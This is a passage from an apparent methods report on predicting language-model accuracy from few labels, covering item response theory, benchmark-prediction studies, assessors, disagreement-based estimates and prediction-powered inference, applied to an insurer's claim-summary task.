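Most IRT studies of language models aim instead to reduce the cost of running a whole benchmark. The best-known early example is *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). It used results for 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table covering six tests and about 29,000 questions. One of the tests, MMLU, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Three quarters of the models served as source models and the rest as targets.

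Maia Polo and colleagues calibrated every question with a multidimensional item response model, then grouped questions with similar parameters. They tested each target model on one representative question per group and estimated its full score in two ways. The first estimate averaged the results, weighting each question by the size of its group. The second, called p-IRT, added the results on the tested questions to the predicted chances of a correct answer on all the others, then divided by the total number of questions.

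Their final method, gp-IRT, combines the two. The weight on the first estimate is

λ = bias²/(bias² + variance),

where the bias is that of the IRT predictions and the variance is that of the weighted average. This has the same form as the shrinkage weight τ²/(τ² + v). If the IRT predictions are typically off by 2 points and the weighted average by 4, the weighted average gets a weight of 20%.

With 100 questions per test, the average error was about 2 percentage points. On MMLU, the error for randomly selected target models almost never exceeded 4 points. The method also did well on the newest models in the data. It was only slightly less accurate for 40 models that developers had specialised in areas such as code, biology or finance, while a method that grouped questions by raw results was clearly less accurate for these models than for others.

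But Maia Polo and colleagues warned that errors could be larger if models' abilities increased rapidly, or if models failed easy questions and answered hard ones correctly. They recommended updating the questions and parameters regularly.

### Choosing questions during the test

Hofmann and colleagues went further and let each result determine the next question, as many computerised exams for people do. Their method starts with an ability estimate, selects the question that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. A correct answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one.

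They tested it on six language models during training, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each. They calibrated six benchmarks using results from 102 other models. One measure was how well a model's performance on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark for the same skill, such as a second test of common sense. The table shows the average difference between predicted and actual rank.

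| Questions asked | Accuracy on random questions | Ability from random questions | Ability from chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 50 or more questions, most of the improvement came from replacing accuracy with ability. Choosing the questions mainly made results steadier from one saved version of the model to the next. With 100 questions, it reduced the measure of fluctuation from 17.8 to 6.1.

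This is some evidence that ability carries over between similar tests better than accuracy does, but ranks don't give an insurer a failure rate. The success rate on the chosen questions isn't a guide either, because the method looks for questions the model has about a 50% chance of getting right, so strong and weak models may both get about half of them right. An insurer would have to convert the ability estimate back into chances of success on calibrated claims.

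Another limit is that questions no source model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, as Hofmann and colleagues explain, so they can't be used to measure how far a stronger model surpasses the source models. The calibration therefore needs results from newer models.

### An audit of the answer keys

IRT can also expose questions with the wrong official answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected results from 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, on 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. They used a four-parameter model:

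P = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The floor c allows for guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely able model matches the official answer. If that answer is right, d should be near 1, but if it is wrong, stronger models will tend to disagree with it more. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better.

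Another AI model, which combined the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 items with the strongest signal had wrong official answers. This figure does not measure agreement with human experts. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the official answer worked nearly as well, at 91.5%.

Wrong answers in the answer key can make a forecast too low or too high. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores only 95%. A model can also score too high by matching the mistakes. One reward model, a type of model that grades other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the detected errors in preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have trained on overlapping data or its developers may have fitted it too closely to the benchmark.

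They also estimated a separate ability for each model on each of 32 groups of items. Reward models were better at judging preferences than at answering factual questions, and a reward model's ability on a particular group typically differed from its average by 0.2 to 0.5. In the example with ability 1, lowering the ability by 0.5 reduces the predicted accuracy on the easier task from 81% to 72%.

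### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested whether methods like these still work when new models are better than old ones. They assembled item-by-item results for at least 84 models on each of 19 benchmarks. Each method estimated a target model's accuracy on the full benchmark using that model's results on only 50 items and the source models' results on all the items.

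In the easy case, a random three quarters of the models were sources and the rest were targets. In the hard case, the bottom half of the models were sources and the top 30% were targets. Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Targets like the sources | Stronger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
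| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Regression that selects its own items (lasso) | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Items and regression weights chosen together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Representative items, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Representative items, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
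| Bias-corrected estimator (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the targets were like the sources, the best method's error was on average 42% lower than the random sample's across the benchmarks. This method drew 10,000 random sets of items, fitted a regression from the results on each set to the full score, and kept the set that predicted best. But a regression on a single random set still lowered the error by 37%, so selecting the items carefully helped much less than fitting the regression.

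With stronger targets, the same method's error was almost three times that of the random sample, and it was worse on all 19 benchmarks. The regression was fitted only to models from the bottom half, and the penalty on large weights pulled its predictions towards those models' average score. If their scores ranged from 30% to 60%, it would tend to predict too low a score for a model whose true score is 85%.

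Using more items reduced the regression's error only slightly, because most of that error was bias. With 200 items instead of 50, the error of regression on a random sample fell from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell from 4.6 to 2.0.

For a much stronger model, the two IRT methods did much better than regression, but neither beat the random sample on average. With 200 items, their errors were 3.0 and 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the success rate on randomly chosen questions.

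Zhang and colleagues also measured how often models were right or wrong on the same items, corrected for chance agreement. Two models with 80% accuracy would match on 68% of items by chance, because both would succeed on 64% and both would fail on 4%. If they actually match on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Almost every method except the plain average had larger estimation errors on target models that were less similar to the source models.

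### Correcting the predictions

Only one method still beat the random sample on average when the targets were stronger. *Augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW) predicts the target's result on every item, then uses the tested items to correct the predictions. It is closely related to prediction-powered inference. For each target model, Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression on the 50 tested items that predicted success from the source models' results on the same item. With a random sample of n items from a benchmark of N, the estimate is

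actual average on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on the rest − predicted average on the sample).

Suppose a model is tested on 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000 and succeeds on 80% of them. If the regression predicts 78% for those 50 and 72% for the other 950, the sample was probably a little easy. The estimate for the full benchmark is 80 − 0.95 × 6, or 74.3%. If every prediction were 10 points too high, the estimate would be the same, because it depends only on the difference between the two predicted averages.

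AIPW reduced the error by about 30% when the target models were like the source models. When the targets were stronger, it reduced the error by about 13% and beat the random sample on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 items, the advantage shrank to 2%.

The gain from AIPW depends on the correlation r between predicted and actual results. If the sample is a small part of the benchmark, AIPW can reduce the variance by a fraction of at most about r². A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the typical error by at most about 13%. Matching the precision of a random sample twice as large requires a correlation of at least about 0.71.

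Zhang and colleagues write that a random sample with twice as many items beats every other method, even when the models are alike. Their averages support this for stronger target models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random items and 4.0 with AIPW on 50. But when the models were alike, 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points, while the three best methods gave 2.7 to 3.0 with only 50. Doubling the random sample is still the safer choice when another 50 items are easy to run, because nobody knows in advance how similar a new model will be to the old ones.

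### A second analysis of the leaderboard data

Bowyer and colleagues got a similar result with different settings, using 30 source models and testing each target on 10% of the items. They reused Zhang and colleagues' data for seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so this is not independent evidence from new models. In their own method, they choose questions that predict the full score without duplicating one another, then fit a regression that can also use pairs of questions.

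| Method | Sources from the full range | Sources from the bottom half, targets from the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' method | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Average of a random sample | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The most accurate method in the first column was again far worse than a random sample in the second. AIPW had the lowest error with stronger targets, but its confidence interval overlapped that of the random sample. Bowyer and colleagues' method still had an error of 7.6 points when the sources came from the bottom 70% of models instead of the bottom half.

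Bowyer and colleagues also held out whole families of models, such as all those from one developer, while keeping source models of varied strength. This hardly affected their own method, and gp-IRT's average error rose only from 1.8 to 2.1 points. Switching to a new developer may therefore reduce a prediction's accuracy less than a large improvement in the model does, though these tests covered only five families.

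### Evidence from how a model solves easy questions

Once every new model answers the old questions correctly, the results no longer help compare those models, but the written record of how a model reached its answer may still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested this on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

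For each half-year, the researchers used models from the previous half-year as references. They called an item saturated if the three best references all got it right. An AI judge then compared pairs of records from different models, using only saturated items that the models had solved. The researchers used the reference models to convert these comparisons into a predicted ability on the remaining, harder items, and checked the prediction against the ability they estimated with IRT from the actual results.

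Pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the references. Other methods, such as having a judge score one record at a time, had errors of 0.86 or more. Their errors also grew as new models moved further beyond the references, while the error of pairwise judging did not. Pairwise judging did better with stronger models than Zhang and colleagues' regressions, but the two studies predict different things.

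The baseline was also easy to beat, because new models are usually stronger than the previous half-year's average. A baseline that added the usual half-yearly improvement would have been a harder test. Among individual subjects, pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity.

Pairwise judging failed badly on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and worked through problems at length before answering. In mathematics, the squared error was 6.20 for five of these models and 0.24 for three conventional ones from the same period. The predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The method could therefore handle stronger conventional models, but not models that solved problems in a new way.

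Even a typical error is large enough to matter to a deployer. A squared error of 0.26 corresponds to about 0.5 units of ability. In the earlier example, changing the ability by that much in either direction gives predictions from 72% to 87% for the easier task and from 28% to 50% for the harder one.

### Why good benchmark predictions may fail on claims

A method can predict a benchmark's total score closely and still be far off on its parts. If it were off by 10 points on each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and the errors were independent, they would average out to about 1.3 points on the total. *tinyBenchmarks* used 100 questions, fewer than two per subject on average, so its 2-point error is no evidence that IRT can predict accuracy on a single subject, let alone on insurance claims.

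Zhang and colleagues also took their 50 items from the benchmark whose scores they were predicting. To do the same, an insurer would need 50 graded summaries of its own claims, plus other models' results on a larger set of those claims. None of these experiments estimated a model's ability from public questions and then checked the predicted accuracy on a separate private task.

The insurer would also have far fewer source models. It might have graded three, while the easy case used 63 of its 84 models as sources. Bowyer and colleagues found that even 15 sources were too few for their method to choose questions well.

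AIPW is the most practical of these methods for an insurer that has kept its old grades, but those grades become less useful as models improve. Suppose an old model got 70% of the claims right, and a new one gets 90% right, failing only on claims that the old one also got wrong. Even with this perfect overlap, the correlation between their results is only 0.51, so the old grades can reduce the typical error by at most 14%. Grades from several old models could help more, because the new model is most likely to fail on claims that all of them got wrong.

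## Tests on held-out tasks: predicting success without local grades

Matrix completion and item response theory can predict a model's success on the insurer's claims only if someone has graded other models on those claims. An *assessor* doesn't need those grades, because it predicts a model's success on an item from the item's text or features. The insurer could train an assessor on public benchmark results and run it on the claims in its files without grading anything. The average predicted chance of success over a random sample of claims would then estimate the model's accuracy on the task.

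Researchers test whether an assessor can predict success on unfamiliar tasks by withholding whole tasks or benchmarks, training it on the rest, and comparing its predictions with the results on the withheld items. This is closer to the insurer's position than hiding random cells of a score table, because the assessor has no results from the withheld task.

### Ranking and calibration

Suppose an assessor makes only two predictions for a thousand claim summaries, and experts then grade all of them.

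| Predicted chance of success | Summaries | Correct | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 558 | 93% |
| 65% | 400 | 236 | 59% |

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the assessor ranks successes above failures. It is the chance that the assessor gave a randomly chosen correct summary a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC here is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

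The *expected calibration error* measures how far predicted percentages are from actual success rates. It sorts predictions into ranges, usually ten of equal width, and finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each range. It averages these gaps, weighted by the number of items in each range. Here that gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 points, or about 0.04.

Using the average score as the forecast gives every summary the same prediction, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The forecast can still be perfectly calibrated, since 79.4% for all thousand summaries would match the overall success rate exactly. With the assessor, the insurer could send out only the 600 summaries with the higher prediction, which would reduce the share of wrong summaries sent from 21% to 7%. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi et al., 2025) is a benchmark that tests a model and an assessor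 together on this kind of screening. It measures how many items they must reject to keep errors among the rest below a set limit.

### Rating what each item demands

Assessors that work from raw text often do badly on unfamiliar kinds of items. Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing 18 general scales for what an item demands and rating every item on them. Eleven cover capabilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

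GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rated each item from 0 to 5 on every scale, with 5 meaning "5 or more". As a rule of thumb, a tenth as many people could solve an item at each level as at the level below, so about one person in 1,000 could solve a level-4 item. Five of the researchers rated a sample and discussed their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good.

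The ratings cover 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on all the items and estimated each model's ability on each scale. For every level of a scale, they calculated the model's success rate on only the items where no other demand was higher. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to these rates. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

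For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and got 62% of the items for that scale right. If the test had contained many more copies of the hardest items, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. The difficulty ratings also don't depend on which other models took the test, unlike the difficulties in item response theory.

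Comparing abilities with demands can explain why tests with similar names give very different scores. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand between 0 and 2 on those scales. It scored 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, which demands less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge.

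The predictions come from a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. Each model gets its own assessor, which learns from the 19 ratings of each item and whether the model got that item right. The assessor doesn't use the ability estimates. Once the ratings exist, training and testing an assessor takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

### Results on new tasks and new benchmarks

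Zhou and colleagues compared this assessor with two that work from the text. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
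|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked items as well as the demand ratings. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings were clearly better, and word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. For GPT-4o, the embeddings' AUROC was 0.40, so they ranked failures above successes more often than not. One likely reason is that words mostly indicate a question's subject, and a subject with hard questions in one benchmark may have easy ones in another.

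The demand-based assessor lost more accuracy on new benchmarks when predicting the success of reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their collection of items, which lacks many combinations of demands and has few items hard enough to challenge the strongest models. They expect better coverage to make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but this is still a hypothesis.

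An AUROC of 0.75 may also overstate how well an assessor can rank items *within* one task. Suppose a model gets 90% right on one task and 50% on another of equal size, and an assessor scores every item with its task's accuracy. The AUROC is 0.74 across both tasks but 0.5 within each. This assessor would estimate task accuracy very well but wouldn't help anyone choose which summaries to check. Zhou and colleagues' tables have one figure per model, so they don't separate ranking within a task from estimating task accuracy.

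Claim summaries also differ from everything in the study. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, to keep automatic grading reliable. They then removed about 12% of the remaining items because two AI graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was right. A summary is long and can be correct in many ways, so the insurer's task is further from the training data than any of the withheld benchmarks.

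### What a calibration error of 0.04 means for one task

The insurer would estimate task accuracy by averaging the assessor's predictions over its claims. The error in that average can't be larger than the calibration error on the same claims, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. If the calibration error on the insurer's claims were 0.04, the estimate would be off by at most 4 percentage points.

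However, the published calibration error of 0.04 covers many benchmarks, and what it implies for one of them depends on how it was calculated. If researchers pool the items from all benchmarks before grouping them by predicted probability, errors on different benchmarks can cancel. Suppose an assessor predicts 80% for every item in 20 equally large benchmarks, and the model gets 95% on ten of them and 65% on the other ten. The calibration error is zero, but the prediction is 15 points off for every benchmark. A pooled calibration error of 0.04 guarantees only that the average prediction over all the items is within 4 points of the average accuracy.

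If researchers instead calculate the calibration error for each benchmark and average the results, an error of 0.04 gives a stronger guarantee. The predicted accuracies are then off by at most 4 points on average, so they can be off by 20 points or more on at most a fifth of the benchmarks. But the prediction for one benchmark in 20 could still be off by as much as 80 points if the other 19 were exact.

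The calibration errors on new benchmarks ranged from 0.014 to 0.058 between models, but the insurer needs to know how much the errors vary between *tasks*, which is the spread that remains after using the assessor's prediction. A combined calibration error of 0.04 can occur with a remaining spread of either 4 points or 15. For a predicted accuracy of 80%, the formula for n₀ makes the prediction worth 99 graded summaries if the spread is 4 points, but only six if it is 15.

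Anyone with the item-by-item data could measure this spread by withholding each task in turn and comparing its predicted and actual accuracy. But the 63 tasks come from only nine published sources, so they are weaker evidence about a new kind of work than 63 unrelated tasks would be.

### Newer models and agents

The newest models in the study date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the best of them still had a good chance of success on level-5 items. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team, which created the scales, says that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since, and calls for new versions of the scales. Without harder items, an assessor for a current model would have few failures to learn from. For example, a model that got 98% of the 16,108 items right would fail only 322.

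Other researchers have started to extend the scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces the rule of thumb for setting levels with estimates of how many people in the world could solve each item. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to study models' propensities, or what they tend to do rather than what they can do. These extensions could improve the ratings, but the insurer would still need to test the predictions on current models to know how accurate they are.

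Some indirect evidence suggests that features of a task could predict whether an agent will succeed. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tested 18 agent systems, including some built on GPT-6 Astra, on 49 business requests that left out important details. Each system's requests were ranked by the quality of its work, and the average correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.71. Requests that were hard for one system were usually hard for the others, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in the request itself.

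Predicting that difficulty could still be hard. Of the 548 runs that scored zero, 78.5% broke a constraint or produced something infeasible, while only 1.5% had an error in the required format. An assessor would have to recognise from the request which business rules an agent was likely to break.

### Forecasts from a written description

If the insurer can't share its claims with an outside service, it could still describe the task in words. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models can forecast scores from such descriptions. They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and used an AI model to help write descriptions of the tests, leaving out the names of the data sets and the results. The forecasting models then predicted each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

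GPT-5's forecasts had a mean error of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, compared with 21.4 for predicting the average score every time. For results from 2025, the errors were 14.8 and 23.0. The 2025 results could not have been in GPT-5's training data, so its similar accuracy on them suggests that it wasn't just reproducing published scores. Seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts from the same kind of description, with a mean error of 19.6 points.

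If the errors are roughly normal, a mean error of 14.8 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18.5. For a task with a predicted accuracy of 80%, such a forecast would be about as informative as four graded summaries. That is little evidence, but the forecast takes almost no work to produce. GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of the same data set would get the higher score, so an insurer might use descriptions to decide which of several tasks to test first.

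Published results on related tasks can make forecasts more accurate. Mittal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LITMUS (RE)AGENT* with 1,500 questions about how models perform in different languages. Half asked for a score, such as a translation model's result for Sanskrit, and half asked which model or language would do best. The forecasting systems could search a collection of research papers, but Mittal and colleagues had removed some of the relevant ones.

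The best system, a team of AI agents, had a mean error of about 10 points, compared with about 16 for GPT-4.1 answering without tools. The team's error was 9.4 points when the remaining papers covered both the language and the model's family, and 11.7 when they covered the family only in very different languages. This difference of 2.3 points is smaller than one might expect.

The error also depended heavily on the type of task, and was 20 points for mathematics and only 5.1 for summarisation. All six systems had errors below 9 points on summarisation, which suggests that those scores were easy to predict. The most accurate system was right on only 21.6% of the questions about which model or language would do best. This is less encouraging than GPT-5's success with pairs, but picking the best of many options is harder than ranking two.

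### Models' forecasts of their own results

The insurer could also ask the model how well it will do. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with four models, the strongest being GPT-4o. The models read rows from 31 data sets on subjects such as health and finance, and estimated the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Ren and colleagues measured performance by the AUROC for the outcomes, which in the hospital example is how well a model ranked patients who returned above those who didn't.

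They first gave each model a description of the task and asked it to predict its own AUROC or rate its confidence. The smaller models' answers were unrelated to their actual performance. GPT-4o's answers were somewhat related to its performance, but less informative than its behaviour on unlabeled rows.

The best predictor of a model's performance on a task was the standard deviation of its predicted probabilities across rows. This explained about 60% of the variance in GPT-4o's performance across the 31 data sets, and 27% for a small Llama model. Models that do badly on a task often give nearly the same probability for every row. In a larger set of 316 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC averaged 0.72 overall and 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation was at least 0.4. There were clear exceptions, so Ren and colleagues recommend this check for screening tasks but not as a substitute for labels.

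Ren and colleagues also tested whether success on one task predicts success on another task with the same data. They hid other columns of each data set and had the models predict them. Performance on those columns was a poor guide to performance on the original outcome. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variance in performance was between data sets, and the rest was between tasks on the same data set. This is partly because some outcomes are harder for any method to predict. When they compared the model with a standard method trained on labels, the share between data sets rose to 53%. Even so, an insurer that has seen a model extract dates accurately from its claims shouldn't assume that the model will summarise them equally well.

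### Estimates from confidence

If a model or an AI judge outputs a confidence for each summary, the insurer can estimate accuracy by averaging those confidences. This assumes that the confidences are calibrated on the insurer's own claims. If summaries with a confidence of 90% are right only 75% of the time, the estimate will be too high no matter how many claims the insurer averages over.

Ren and colleagues found that such errors can be large and mostly in one direction. The median calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini's probabilities and 0.17 for the small Llama model's. On many tasks, a model's probabilities were nearly all too high or nearly all too low. The models could still be good at ranking, and their more extreme predictions tended to be more accurate, especially on tasks they did well. An insurer might therefore be able to use a model's confidence to choose which claims to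 check without relying on its average confidence to estimate accuracy.

Using graded benchmark items to adjust the model's confidence can correct an error that is the same everywhere. But this assumes the model is overconfident by the same amount on claims as on the benchmarks.

### Estimates from disagreement

When two models give different yes-or-no answers to the same question, exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose two models decide whether to accept each claim. Let d be the share of claims on which they disagree and s the share on which both are wrong. Their average error rate is then

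d/2 + s.

If the two models disagree on 18% of claims, their average error rate is at least 9%. This lower limit requires no labels or assumptions about the models. But s, the share of claims that both models get wrong, is unknown and could be as high as 82%, so their average error rate could be as high as 91%.

An estimate requires an assumption about shared errors. If the two models have equal error rates below 50% and their errors are independent, a disagreement rate of 18% means that each is wrong 10% of the time. With three models, the error rates don't have to be equal. For each pair, let r be twice the share of claims on which they agree, minus 1. If errors are independent and each model is right more than half the time, the first model's error rate e₁ satisfies

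(1 − 2e₁)² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃.

Suppose the first two models agree on 82% of claims, and each agrees with the third on 74%. Then r₁₂ is 0.64 and the other two values are 0.48, so e₁ is 10%. The insurer appears to have measured the model's accuracy without grading any decisions.

Now suppose that all three models also misread one unusual policy clause, which affects a tenth of the claims, and otherwise behave as before. The first model's true error rate rises to 19%, but its estimated error rate falls to about 9% because the models agree on all of those wrong decisions. Agents tended to struggle with the same cases in *FDE-Bench*, so assuming that models err independently is risky. Using the relation between agreement and accuracy found for image classifiers avoids that assumption, but requires the relation to be the same on the new task. None of these calculations applies directly to summaries.

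### Predicting the quality of one summary

A prediction of right or wrong may be too crude for long answers. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) instead predict a quality score for each answer, with a 95% interval, in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*. Their tests include summarisation, translation and writing code. Their method uses the finished answer, unlike an assessor that predicts success in advance.

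The method takes the model's stated confidence, or the consistency among several of its answers, and uses graded examples to learn how these signals relate to the quality score. Hsu and colleagues report that 16 examples can be enough for useful predictions. The method worked more consistently than showing an AI judge some graded examples and asking it for a score and an interval.

With 16 examples, the intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions, because a conformal range at 95% confidence needs at least 19. The examples also have to come from the task itself. An insurer with 16 randomly chosen, graded summaries could already estimate the AI model's accuracy on the task directly, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points if the true accuracy is 80%.

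## Sampling experiments: a few labels per task combined with other information

An insurer with 16 graded summaries has an unbiased but noisy estimate of how often the model summarises the insurer's claims correctly. The insurer may also have earlier models' results, the model's scores on other tasks, or an AI judge's grades for thousands of other summaries. Researchers have run experiments on test sets for which they already know every result to measure how much such information improves the estimate.

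### How the experiments work

The researcher hides all the results, reveals a small random sample, and uses each method to estimate accuracy from that sample. Each method's error is the difference between its estimate and the accuracy on the full set. The researcher repeats this hundreds of times with a new sample each time.

Suppose a model gets 200 of a task's 250 questions right, so its accuracy is 80%. Three random samples of 25 questions might give direct estimates of 84%, 72% and 88%. The errors are 4, −8 and 8 points, and the typical error is their root mean square, 6.9 points. If a method also gives a 95% interval for each sample, its coverage is the share of intervals that contain 80%.

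In these experiments, a computer draws the sample at random, and the hidden results come from the same model, instructions and grading as the revealed ones. A deployer may not have either advantage. The experiments can therefore compare ways of using a random sample, but they can't show how a method performs when the sample isn't random or when the model, instructions or grading change. The "true" accuracy is also only the accuracy on that particular set of questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

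### Correcting an AI judge with a few labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines a cheap prediction for every item with true labels for a few. Its estimate of accuracy is

average prediction over all items + average of (label − prediction) over the labeled items.

The second term measures the predictions' average error and corrects for it. Kawano and colleagues point out that this is the difference estimator of classical survey sampling.

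Suppose an AI judge grades 10,000 claim summaries and passes 86% of them. Experts then grade 50 of these, chosen at random:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find it correct | 36 | 2 |
| Experts find it wrong | 6 | 6 |

The experts found 38 of the 50 summaries correct (76%), while the judge passed 42 (84%). The judge's pass rate was therefore 8 points too high on this sample. Subtracting those 8 points from its 86% pass rate on all the summaries gives a PPI estimate of 78%. The form used for AIPW gives the same estimate by adding 2 points to the experts' 76%, because the judge's pass rate was 2 points higher on all the summaries than on the sample.

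The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error. But a bad judge can make the estimate noisier. The estimate's variance depends on how much the difference between the label and the judge's prediction varies between items, and subtracting a prediction unrelated to the label adds variation.

### Tuning and the factor 1 − ρ²

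Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this problem by adding a weight λ:

direct estimate + λ × (average prediction over all items − average prediction over the labeled items).

With λ = 1, this is ordinary PPI. With λ = 0, it ignores the predictions. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, so the best choice is the one with the lowest variance. If there are many more items than labels, the variance with n labels is about

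(Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f)) / n.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f). Substituting this back gives

(Var(y)/n) × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and labels. The direct estimate has a variance of Var(y)/n, so the predictions reduce it by a fraction ρ².

In the insurer's sample, ρ is 0.52 and the best λ is 0.61, so the tuned estimate is 76 + 0.61 × 2, or about 77%. Its standard error is 5.2 points, compared with 5.5 for ordinary PPI and 6.0 for the 50 labels alone. By the same formula, ordinary PPI has a larger standard error than the labels alone whenever the best λ is below one half.

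The table shows how many labels alone would be as precise as 50 labels combined with predictions.

| Correlation ρ | Reduction in variance | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 55 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 98 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 139 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 263 |

Predictions with a correlation of 0.3 reduce the variance only as much as five more labels would, so a judge has to be quite good to save an expert much time. The gain is also smaller when there are few unlabeled claims and the insurer wants to estimate the model's reliability on future ones. With n labeled claims and N others that have only the judge's grade, the variance falls by a fraction ρ²N/(n + N) instead of ρ². For 50 labeled claims and 200 others, that is four fifths of the reduction in the table.

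### How much an AI judge can save

The best judges may be no better than the newest models they judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This holds for every unbiased method of combining grades with labels, however many grades the judge provides.

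A yes-or-no task shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model decides whether to accept each claim and is right 80% of the time. A judge, also right 80% of the time, makes its own decision on each claim and marks the model wrong whenever they disagree. The judge's marks are then wrong on 20% of claims. In the most helpful case, it catches all of the model's errors (20% of claims) and wrongly rejects another 20%, so half of its rejections are false alarms and ρ² is 0.375. In the least helpful case, it makes exactly the same errors as the model, so it never rejects anything and saves no labels.

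If the model and the judge were both 99% accurate, half of the judge's rejections would still be false alarms in the most helpful case, and ρ² would be 0.495. ρ² approaches one half as their shared accuracy approaches 100%.

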